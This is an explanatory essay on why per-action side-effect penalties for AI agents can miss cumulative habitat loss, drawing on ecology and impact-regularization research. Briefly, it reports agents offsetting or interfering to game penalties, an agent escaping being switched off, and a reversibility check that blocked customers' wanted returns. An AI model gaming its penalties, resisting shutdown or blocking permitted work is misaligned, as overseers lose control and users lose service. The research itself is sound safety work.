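# Cumulative habitat loss and why side-effect penalties on single actions can miss it

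## Habitat loss by small steps, and what a side-effect penalty is

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task doesn't require. It is meant to discourage needless damage. Designers usually compute the penalty for one action of one agent at a time, but much environmental damage builds up over many actions. A habitat, meaning the kind of place where a species can feed, shelter and breed, often disappears through a long series of minor clearings, drains and roads. Planners call this a cumulative effect, which is the combined effect of many past, present and expected actions on one resource, whoever takes them.

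An invented forest of 100 equal patches, home to a species of beetle, illustrates the problem. A cleared patch grows back in ten years if left alone. The beetle survives only while more than 30 patches stand, and once it disappears it does not return, even if the whole forest recovers. The sharp limit at 30 is a simplification.

Each clearing in this forest removes one per cent of the trees for ten years. The first leaves 99 patches standing, and the sixty-ninth leaves 31, which is still enough for the beetle. If the seventieth comes before any of the others has grown back, it leaves 30, and the beetle dies out. This can happen without anyone being careless. Seventy landowners might clear one patch each, or one company might clear ten a year for seven years, and each clearing would look like a small, temporary change.

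### Decisions that nobody took

The economist Alfred Kahn gave this pattern its usual name in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was a railway serving Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all seasons and weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The railway earned too little to continue and shut the line in May 1959, which dismayed commuters even though they had been avoiding the train.

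Each traveller was choosing how to make one trip, assuming the train would still be there for the next, while the railway had to choose whether to run a service at all. Kahn's general point was that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns those choices into a large outcome X equal to 100x, it does not follow that they would have voted for X. As a test, Kahn proposed asking residents what they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If they would pledge more than they actually spend on tickets, the closure was a market failure, and low ticket sales were a poor guide to what the service was worth to them. Kahn based the claim that the pledges would have been larger on introspection.

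Some such test is necessary because small decisions very often add up to something people can live with. If a café loses its customers one by one and closes, its closing may not deprive anybody of much. The Ithaca case also depends on the train having value even to people who were not using it that day, and on the railway being unable to close one hundredth of the line for each traveller who stayed away. Similarly, a landowner deciding about one patch gives the beetle no weight, and the beetle cannot die out by one seventieth.

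In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment. One of his cases is the coastal marsh of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned this loss. People converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, deciding on each one separately, and nobody ever asked whether the two states should give up half their marshes. Odum thought the public would probably have favoured preservation. That is plausible, but it is a guess, since the two-page article offers no survey and cites only Kahn.

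Odum's account of the Florida Everglades includes harm that, unlike the loss of half a marsh, is not the sum of many small losses of land. The small decisions there were to build one more drainage canal, one more road or retirement village, or one more well for Miami's drinking water. Together they cut the flow of surface water into the national park, made droughts worse and encouraged unusually hot fires. Carefully assessing the land each canal took up would not have predicted the fires.

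Researchers in Australia have since measured something close to what Odum described. A federal law in force since 2000 requires developers to refer a project to the federal government if it is likely to have a significant impact on threatened species. *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* combined satellite data on forest and woodland with the ranges of 1,638 threatened or migratory species and threatened ecological communities. Between 2000 and 2017, people cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, and over 93 per cent of that clearing was never referred to the federal government for assessment.

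Referral did not guarantee much protection either. The Conversation's *Death by 775 cuts* reports that, since 2000, 775 of the development proposals referred to the government had overlapped the potential habitat of the southern black-throated finch, a Queensland bird, and that the government had refused one. A proposal can overlap potential habitat without destroying it, and most of the finch's habitat had gone before 2000, mainly to agriculture. Stronger evidence comes from a University of Queensland news release, in which Martin Taylor, a co-author of research on clearing in Queensland and New South Wales, said that numerous species had lost most of their referred habitat to projects that the regulator classed as "non-significant". For the tiger quoll, a marsupial predator, the share was 82 per cent. Taylor said that neither the law nor the regulator had ever set a clear threshold, such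 as a number of hectares for a given species, at which an impact becomes significant.

Small clearings contribute much more to some losses than to others, though. In the tropics, clearings often smaller than two hectares made up only 5 per cent of the disturbed forest area between 1990 and 2020 but 56 per cent of the net loss of carbon, according to *Tiny clearings with a big impact*, the European Space Agency's summary of a study in *Nature*. The study, *Small persistent humid forest clearings drive tropical forest biomass losses* (2026), measured carbon and not habitat, so the 56 per cent is not a share of lost species. The two figures differ because humid forest that people turn into cropland, pasture or road often fails to grow back. The ten-year recovery in the invented forest likewise depends on people leaving the cleared patch alone.

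### Rewards, side effects and penalties

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task and acts on its surroundings with the tools it has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loop for agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and notes that self-driving cars and chess engines also work in loops. Designers train many agents with a reward, a number that a program computes as the agent acts and that is higher when the task is going well. The agent learns to maximize its total reward, and training gives no weight to anything the designer leaves out of it.

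*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of side effects with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and earns no extra reward.

Suppose delivering the box earns 10 points and taking the detour loses 1 point for the extra time. The straight path then earns 10 and the detour 9, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer subtracts 5 points for a broken vase, the straight path earns only 5 and the robot takes the detour. The penalty discourages breaking the vase but doesn't rule it out. If the detour lost 6 points instead of 1, it would earn only 4, and the robot would still take the straight path.

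A designer can write a penalty that names the vase, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the agent for "change to the environment" in general. They argued that the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good. Deciding how to measure change, and what to compare it against, is a problem in itself. They also mentioned giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which is closer to a cap on total damage than to a penalty on each action, although their budget would have covered only a single agent.

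A side effect is any change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) uses the narrower term "negative side effects" for the undesired ones. It gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Negative side effects can arise even when an agent has a legitimate goal, such as a clean floor, because its model of the world covers only some of what its actions affect.

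In the forest, the task might be to lay a track between two villages, with a patch of trees in the way instead of a vase. An agent that looks for the shortest route will clear the patch unless the penalty for clearing it outweighs the extra length of the detour. If the agent's task is to clear the patch, then the clearing is what its owner asked for, and the side effect is whatever the clearing does to the beetle.

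### Where AI already touches land

AI systems already take part in decisions about land, so far mostly through office work. In the United States, federal agencies often have to write an environmental impact statement before a major project such as a new data centre or power line. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) reports a test, run with OpenAI, of whether coding agents could draft sections of these statements. The test used 102 cases from published statements. The lead researcher called the results promising and said the systems still need human oversight.

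Other tools bear more directly on the decision. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) describes $14 million of spending on AI at three federal agencies. One of the tools will help officials judge whether a project needs a full impact statement or only a shorter environmental assessment, which determines how closely anyone examines a modest project. Emily Domenech, who heads the council that funds the tools, said they do not replace the people who authorise permits. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Pushes AI Tools To Speed Federal Permitting* (2026) reports that the administration is also making wider use of categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of project from detailed review on the ground that such projects do not normally have significant effects.

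In England, three councils are testing a prototype that sorts householders' planning applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, according to the government's announcement, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. The housing ministry's digital team aims to cut the time per application from eight weeks to four and, in the long term, to process routine decisions almost instantly (MHCLG Digital, *Using AI to support planning decisions*, 2026). A single loft conversion affects little habitat, but the tool would make a very large number of such small decisions quick and easy. This could worsen cumulative habitat loss or help limit it, since software that handles every application could also keep a running total of the habitat they remove together.

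Machines in the field are further behind. Scientific American reported on the first autonomous logging machine, a forwarder that drove down a forest path in Sweden, found stacked logs and loaded them onto its trailer. It does not choose which trees to fell. Researchers have since published *FORWARD* (2025), a dataset recorded on a forwarder in rough terrain, partly to help others develop autonomous control of forest machines. On farms, the concern is more about which kinds of farming the machines make profitable than about how they move. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn that precision farming may encourage single-crop agriculture to expand at the expense of more varied landscapes. They also cite the data centres that run AI as a cause of fragmented habitat, but that damage comes from building the infrastructure, not from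 an agent's actions.

Nobody appears to have documented habitat loss caused by many small actions of AI agents. Schön and colleagues name no such case and describe the evidence for large-scale ecosystem disruption by AI as unquantified. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also find that environmental harms are difficult to attribute to AI or to specific actors, and many scattered clearings would presumably be among the hardest to attribute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in which environmental harm was one of five risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years, even after mitigation. But the severity scale did not directly include harm to animals, so we can learn little from their answers about losses like the beetle's.

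### Do the charges add up to the loss?

Teams of robots offer a partial parallel. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies teams in which each robot causes little or no harm when it works alone. In its warehouse example, several robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at once and block people from getting past. A designer who tested the robots one at a time would find nothing to penalise. According to the paper, most earlier research on side effects dealt with a single agent or treated other agents as part of the environment. The corridor is a milder case than the forest because it clears as soon as the robots move on. Forest clearings can coexist for years, and the agents that make the first and the seventieth may never meet.

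Penalizing each action for its own effect can cover the whole loss in the vase example, where a single action does all the damage. It may well cover the loss of standing trees too, since seventy penalties for one patch each add up to the penalty for seventy patches. If the penalty per patch is high enough, most agents will take the detour and the beetle will never be in danger. The loss of the beetle itself is harder to penalize this way, because the beetle was still there after sixty-nine of the seventy clearings.

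## What a per-step penalty charges, and when the charges add up

To charge an agent for changing its surroundings, a designer needs a number for how much it has changed them. Most proposals obtain that number by comparing the actual state of the world with a baseline, a state that the designer treats as undisturbed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

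r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline, and d measures how far s deviates from s′. The weight β, written as λ in other papers, determines how large the penalty is for a given deviation.

The weight on the penalty also lets an agent make changes that its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette. Under a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. The agent will also make other penalized changes if the reward is large enough.

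### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten, so the penalty gives the agent an incentive to take the dish off the belt, which they call interference. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that even the moving hands of a clock would count as a deviation. In a forest, an agent with this baseline would have reason to stop other landowners from cutting down trees.

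A second option, inaction since the start, uses the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But this creates a new problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting.

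Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. The agent is then penalized once for lifting the vase, in the step that earns the reward. From the next step on, the baseline also contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This solution also removes useful offsetting, such as closing a door that the agent had to open, and designers have to add a simulation of the future, called an inaction rollout, to catch delayed effects. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent that merely spills coffee in the car gets no penalty when compared with that outcome. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side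 Effects*, regard the design of safe baselines for continuous control tasks as an open problem.

### Measuring the deviation

Given a baseline, the designer still has to choose d. One approach relies on reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves

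where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent is already at y, R is 1, and if it can never get there, R is 0. With γᵣ below 1, longer journeys lower R. With γᵣ equal to 1, the undiscounted case, the length of the journey makes no difference, and R is simply the best available chance of ever arriving.

The unreachability measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

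d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking a hundred vases therefore carries the same penalty as breaking one, so after the first, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking more.

Relative reachability corrects this by considering every possible state x, not just the baseline:

d(s; s′) = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

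The penalty is the average amount by which the agent's action has made states harder to reach. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so it increases the penalty. States that have become easier to reach do not reduce it.

The attainable utility measure replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which describe tasks the agent is not actually performing, and the measure is

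d(s; s′) = average over all auxiliary rewards i of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where Vᵢ(s) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. It charges for gains in ability as well as losses. Their reason is that an agent which escapes being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would let it escape for free.

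### The tests of 2018 to 2020

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of baseline and measure, averaging over 20 training runs. With the starting-state baseline, agents under relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions put the vase back. In a third world, an agent had to move a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved. Unreachability failed there with all three baselines, because even after the reversible push the agent could not get both the box and itself back to where they had been. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed in all three worlds with the stepwise inaction baseline.

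The agents had the help of a perfect simulator to work out what inaction would lead to. For each penalty in each world, the researchers also picked the β that scored best on a hidden measure of the desired behaviour. A designer who does not already know the desired behaviour cannot tune β that way. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

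Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects in their gridworlds, even though none of the rewards described those side effects. This apparently worked because actions that damage one goal tend to damage many. The version of their agent that learned without a model of the world failed one test, in which it should have left its off-switch alone, because the effect of disabling the switch came one step too late for the penalty to count it in full.

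### Penalties for language-model agents

Much of the recent work concerns language models that act through software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes when they evaluate such agents, not when they train them. An exception is *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents that make real telephone calls, for example to dispute a bill, using a reward for the outcome and penalties for forbidden steps.

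A direct descendant of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In place of auxiliary rewards they use scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models that each judge one aspect of a proposed action. The charge is the sum of the differences between the scores for that action and the scores for a cautious default. The weight changes after every step:

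new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. A harmful step raises the penalty for deviating, and a harmless one lowers it slightly. In a text adventure game, ethical violations fell from 21.5 per cent of steps without a penalty to 10.9 per cent with a target of 10 per cent, while the average game reward fell only from 54.0 to 49.0.

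That target is a long-run average, not a total. If the target were 5 per cent, seventy violations in 1,400 steps would meet it exactly. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns reversibility into a check before each action. It uses hand-written rules to look for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed change, such as a new flight booking. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. Average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. In the retail domain, the check mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have wanted. In an airline test with one model, a version whose rules allowed almost no changes did about as well as the full version, so the benefit may have come from blocking actions often rather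 than from judging reversibility.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Under their suggested policy, an agent may take a restorable action without asking and report it afterwards. An action is restorable only if it leaves a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back itself, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing can do damage, since when the researchers restored a saved file after someone else had edited it, the later edits disappeared in every trial. Physical changes, such as felling a tree, belong to a stricter class, for which the agent must ask a person each time.

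Outside language models, *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports more than 99 per cent fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two test environments. This result depended on the agent being able to roll back a bad step, whereas undoing a forest clearing means waiting for the trees to grow back. An explicit penalty has also reduced harm among language-model agents working side by side. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), by Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, the share of favours between agents that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, though the agents also did each other fewer favours.

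### One clearing in the forest

Relative reachability gives a small penalty or none for clearing a single patch in the forest of 100. Suppose all 100 patches are standing, each step lasts a year, and the agent clears one patch. The baseline is the full forest.

Without discounting, the penalty is zero. From a forest with 99 patches, the agent can wait ten years for the missing one to regrow and then go on to any state it could have reached before, so every value of R is the same as if it had done nothing. The same reasoning applies to any reversible change, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the undiscounted measure penalizes only irreversible ones.

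With discounting, the ten-year wait can reduce a state's reachability. If γᵣ is 0.99, as in the gridworld tests, waiting ten steps multiplies reachability by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. No state can therefore lose more than 9.6 per cent of its reachability, so the penalty, which is the average loss, can't exceed 0.096. The actual penalty is lower because many states are no harder to reach than before, including many in which the same patch is cleared.

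Either answer is defensible for a patch that will grow back in ten years. It is harder to tell whether the penalties for many clearings add up to the loss those clearings cause together.

### Adding up the charges

Elementary algebra answers this for the stepwise inaction baseline. Let V(s) be a number for how much of what matters is present in state s, such as the share of the forest still standing. The states the world passes through are s(0), s(1) and so on up to s(T). Let s′(t) be the state that would have followed s(t−1) had the agent done nothing at step t. The fall in V during that step is V(s(t−1)) − V(s(t)), and subtracting and adding V(s′(t)) splits it into two parts:

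V(s(t−1)) − V(s(t)) = [V(s(t−1)) − V(s′(t))] + [V(s′(t)) − V(s(t))]

Adding up all the steps from 1 to T makes the intermediate values on the left cancel, because each step begins where the previous one ended. What remains is

V(s(0)) − V(s(T)) = Σ [V(s(t−1)) − V(s′(t))] + Σ [V(s′(t)) − V(s(t))]

The total loss equals the change that would have happened anyway plus the change the agent's actions caused. A per-step penalty charges only for the agent's part.

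Now suppose there is one agent and nothing else alters the forest. Doing nothing then leaves the forest unchanged, so s′(t) equals s(t−1), and the change that would have happened anyway is zero at every step. The charges therefore add up to the whole loss. If the agent clears seventy patches before any of them has regrown, the penalty is 0.01 for each patch and 0.70 in total, which equals the share of the forest lost.

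This holds for the beetle too, provided that V includes it. Let V be the share of the forest standing, plus 0.5 if the beetle is present. The penalty is still 0.01 for each of the first sixty-nine clearings, but 0.51 for the seventieth. The seventieth clearing carries the whole penalty for the beetle, although the other sixty-nine were just as necessary to its disappearance. For a single agent this makes no difference, because the same agent receives all seventy penalties. In this case, the most favorable one for per-step penalties, an agent that receives a reward of 0.05 for each clearing will stop at sixty-nine.

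Relative reachability and attainable utility both fit the pattern. Relative reachability averages over many such values V, one for every state, and attainable utility averages over one for every auxiliary reward. Neither reduces the total penalty when a value rises, so the penalties add up to at least the fall in the average. The unreachability measure is not a difference between two values of V, so the identity does not apply to it.

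If the forest regrows by itself, the penalties can add up to more than the net loss. An agent that clears the same patch once every ten years for fifty years receives a total penalty of 0.05, even though the patch has regrown by the end. If others are clearing forest too, an agent's penalties fall short of the net loss. When seventy agents clear one patch each, each agent is penalized only for its own patch, and the other sixty-nine count as change that would have happened anyway.

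In 2022 Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a penalty with this cancellation built in. As Naiff and Goel describe it in *Low-impact agency* (2023), the penalty at each step is the deviation after the action, slightly discounted, minus the deviation before it. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the deviation at the end. Most of the penalty for clearing a patch is therefore cancelled once the patch has regrown, but the penalty for the beetle never is. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent also has an incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because that cancels the penalty for rescuing it.

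All of this depends on whether V reflects the harm. Undiscounted reachability doesn't count temporary loss, so the first clearing drew no penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related point that attainable utility and similar methods protect the agent's own options. A beetle's disappearance adds to the penalty only if it removes a state or spoils a goal that the measure includes.

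### A price is not a cap

Even when the penalties account for the whole loss, they may not prevent it. Suppose that V counts only trees and that each clearing gives the agent a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.01. After seventy clearings, the agent has received 3.50 in rewards and 0.70 in penalties, for a net gain of 2.80. The penalty for the trees was correct at every step and in total, but the agent still gained by clearing each patch, and the beetle disappeared along with the trees.

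A cap on the total would work differently, because no reward would be large enough to justify a clearing beyond the limit. In theory the two are related. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight at which an agent penalized for damage behaves just as it would under a given limit. A designer could then choose λ to communicate a limit.

The right penalty depends on the tasks' rewards, however. In the forest, every clearing earns a reward of 0.05. The agent makes all seventy clearings if the penalty per patch is below that and none if it is higher, so no fixed penalty gets it to clear sixty and stop. If some clearings are worth more than others, a suitable penalty can limit the agent to the sixty most valuable, but only for a list of tasks that the designer knows in advance. When tasks with higher rewards arrive, the agent will clear more under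 the same penalty, whereas a cap would still limit it to sixty.

V need not be linear. If it fell faster as the forest shrank, each clearing would incur a larger penalty than the last, and the agent could well stop at sixty. Such a penalty is a good option where the designer knows roughly how much forest the beetle needs, but setting a sensible cap requires the same knowledge.

Tuning the weight by trial is less reliable. Designers usually start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. Naiff and Goel observe that this assumes a smooth transition from safe and ineffective to harmful and effective, with a usable range in between. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in fixed steps might take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The forest with seventy equal tasks is an extreme case because no λ gives a result in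 between. A designer who tuned λ on a single track between two villages would see one patch disappear for a good reason and would have no cause to raise λ again.

### Charges that shrink or vanish

Rounding can remove the charges altogether. A designer may not want to penalize trivial effects, and Naiff and Goel discuss an "impact tolerance" that defines which impacts are acceptably small. If the designer applies such a tolerance to each action separately, so that any charge below 0.02 becomes zero, seventy clearings at 0.01 incur no penalty. The algebra no longer helps, because the agent is no longer charged the differences in V. If the tolerance applied to the running total instead, the agent would use it up with its second clearing.

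The scoring rule in *POLAR* has a similar effect. Kang and colleagues give a sequence of steps the score of its weakest step, so seventy steps that each score 0.81 also score 0.81 together and pass the threshold of 0.80. This rule is sensible for the danger they have in mind, a single mistake that nobody can undo, but wrong for a loss that consists of small imperfections. However, a rule that added up small imperfections would end up refusing long sequences of harmless steps.

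Discounting of rewards, which is separate from the discounting inside R, also lowers the total. Many agents learn to maximize a sum in which anything t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ at 0.99 and one clearing per step, seventy charges of 0.01 come to about 0.51 instead of 0.70. This matters little if each reward arrives with its charge, because both shrink equally, but it matters more if the reward comes first. An agent that committed to all seventy clearings and collected its whole reward at the start would count the loss of the beetle, worth 0.5 in V, as only 0.25, because the charge for it would be sixty-nine steps away.

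### When buying the loss is a fair trade

An agent that causes damage and incurs the penalty may be doing the right thing. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built gridworlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent gets a reward for reaching a goal and incurs a side-effect penalty computed from random auxiliary rewards. When an empty vat was in the way, 3.8 per cent of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5 per cent with it. When a person was trapped in the vat, an agent with the penalty but no incentive to help others left almost every vat intact and almost every person inside. With that incentive added, the agent smashed the vat and rescued the person in 99.8 per cent of runs, which a cap of zero broken vats would have prevented.

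The forest example is similar. If each clearing is worth 0.05 to people, and V captures everything they lose, including the beetle, then only the first sixty-nine clearings are worthwhile. An agent with the right penalty stops there without a cap, and a cap of sixty would have prevented nine worthwhile clearings. The penalty is only as accurate as those two valuations.

It can fail because V measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless waste, and changing λ cannot correct this because the penalty measures mass, not toxicity. A V that counts trees and leaves out the beetle has the same defect. The reward can be wrong too, for instance if it counts only what a clearing is worth to the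 landowner while the loss falls on everybody else.

There may also be harms that people would not accept in exchange for any benefit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a principle from Bajgar and Horenovsky that other goals should never overrule an AI system's check against violating basic human rights. It also describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues with nearly the opposite ordering. The assigned task has priority, and the agent reduces side effects only within a "slack", the amount of task performance that its designer is willing to lose. With a slack of 10 per cent, an agent laying a track would go round a patch if the detour increased the cost by no more than 10 per cent. Otherwise it would clear the patch, even if it was the thirty-first patch standing.

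## How reversible clearings can lead to an irreversible loss

If an agent clears the thirty-first patch standing, the trees on it will grow back, so in one sense the clearing is reversible. Whether the overall damage is reversible depends on what has to return. A patch's vegetation returns within ten years if people leave it alone. The pattern of the landscape, meaning how much forest stands at one time and how the patches are arranged, returns only if people also stop clearing elsewhere. The beetle returns only if some beetles have survived within reach of the forest.

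An inspector who visited all seventy cleared patches could truthfully describe each clearing as temporary. Ten years after the last clearing, the forest would have fully grown back in its old pattern, but it would have no beetles.

### Where a limit like 30 comes from

A standard model in ecology produces a limit very like the beetle's 30 patches. Ovaskainen and Hanski (2003), in *Extinction threshold in metapopulation models*, trace the model to Richard Levins, who in 1969 treated a species as a network of local populations, each of which may die out or send colonists to empty patches. Lande added habitat destruction in 1987. The result is

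dp/dt = cp(h − p) − ep

Here h is the share of all 100 patches still standing, and p is the share of all 100 where beetles live. Each occupied patch sends out c colonizing parties per year (the colonization rate), and local populations die out at rate e. Colonists arrive at patches at random. Only the share h − p that reach a standing patch without beetles start a new population, and any that arrive on cleared ground die.

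The number of occupied patches is steady when new populations balance lost ones, which happens when c(h − p) = e. Solving for p gives

p* = h − e/c

The beetle can persist only if p* is above zero, so h must exceed e/c, the extinction threshold. With c at 0.10 and e at 0.03 a year, the threshold is 0.30, or 30 patches.

These rates also explain why the beetle can die out while good habitat remains. A local population lasts about 33 years on average. When beetles are rare and the whole forest is standing, it founds about 3.3 new populations in that time. With 30 patches standing, 70 per cent of the colonists die on cleared ground, and each population founds at most one successor. With fewer than 30, the populations no longer replace themselves. Ovaskainen and Hanski note that the same equation describes an infection in a partly vaccinated population, where the infection can disappear before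 everyone is immune.

According to the formula, beetles occupy 70 patches when all 100 stand, 20 when 50 stand and only 1 when 31 stand. Each clearing reduces the number of occupied patches by one in the long run, so the beetle declines steadily, but its ability to recover disappears abruptly when p reaches zero. At that point dp/dt is zero for every value of h, so regrowing all 100 patches does not bring the beetle back. A population with a small p above zero starts to spread again once h exceeds 0.30.

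A designer can use this when choosing V, the number whose fall triggers a per-step penalty. If V is the number of patches that beetles will occupy in the long run, rather than just whether the beetle is present, each clearing incurs one-seventieth of the penalty for losing the beetle altogether. But the designer would need good estimates of c and e, and an inaction rollout long enough for the beetle's numbers to settle.

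### Clearing that never stops

In the invented forest the beetle dies out at once, but under Levins's equation it dies out only if the forest stays below the threshold for long enough. If 70 patches chosen at random disappeared together, beetles would remain in about 21 of the other 30, and in about 17 ten years later. By then the trees would have grown back and the beetle could recover.

Continual clearing can cause more than a temporary decline, even if every patch grows back. Keymer, Marquet and colleagues (2000) modelled habitat patches that disappear and return in *Extinction Thresholds and Metapopulation Persistence in Dynamic Landscapes*. Clearing an occupied patch kills the beetles in it, and the patch grows back empty, so clearing adds to the rate at which local populations die out. If people clear a share k of the standing patches each year, the threshold rises from e/c to (e +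 k)/c. If regrowth takes ten years on average, the standing share settles at 0.1/(0.1 + k). For the beetle, these formulas give the following long-run figures.

| Share of standing patches cleared each year | Patches standing | Threshold | Patches with beetles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 1% | 91 | 40 | 51 |
| 2% | 83 | 50 | 33 |
| 3% | 77 | 60 | 17 |
| 4% | 71 | 70 | 1 |
| 5% | 67 | 80 | 0 |

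At a clearing rate slightly above 4 per cent a year, the beetle dies out with about 71 patches still standing. People would be clearing only about three patches a year, and every one would grow back. A rule that at least 40 patches must stand at any time would never stop a clearing, because it limits how much forest is missing, not how often people clear it. A per-step penalty for clearing trees does better because it applies to every clearing, however much forest has regrown, though it may still be too low to stop anyone.

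Keymer and colleagues also simulated a grid in which colonists could reach only the eight neighbouring cells. Species needed more habitat, and longer-lasting patches, than the formulas suggest. When only 35 per cent of a fixed landscape was habitable, the habitat broke into isolated clusters and populations could not spread beyond the ones they started in. But when patches slowly disappeared and reappeared, new patches occasionally connected the clusters and populations spread across the whole grid. Faster turnover reduced the number of occupied patches again. Some movement of clearings around a landscape may therefore be better for a species than a permanent set of isolated clusters.

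### What the threshold assumes

The Levins model assumes infinitely many identical patches, all equally easy to reach from one another. Ovaskainen and Hanski call these assumptions "blatantly unrealistic". In their version, patches differ in size and position, and the "metapopulation capacity" has to exceed e/c, rather than the amount of habitat. This capacity also depends on how the patches are arranged. Losing a large, central patch lowers it more than losing a small, remote one, so a penalty of 0.01 for every patch would be too low for some and too high for others.

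How a forest shrinks can greatly change the threshold. Ovaskainen and Hanski compare two versions of a network that starts with ten patches. In one, clearing thins out the patches across a fixed area, so more and more colonists fail to reach a patch, and the species is bound to die out once six patches are left. In the other, the landscape shrinks along with the number of patches, so the remaining ones stay as close together as before, and the species lasts until only two are left.

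Because real populations are also subject to chance, a small network can lose its species even above the threshold. Having many patches protects against this only if they don't all have bad years together. If the correlation between changes in different patches is 0.1, even a very large number of patches protects no better than ten independent ones would.

In some species, colonists must arrive in numbers to find mates, which ecologists call an Allee effect. When such a species becomes sparse, it founds too few new populations to sustain itself. One exceptionally bad year can push it below the point of recovery, after which it tends towards extinction even if nobody clears another patch. Ovaskainen and Hanski note that such tipping points remain difficult to demonstrate in the field.

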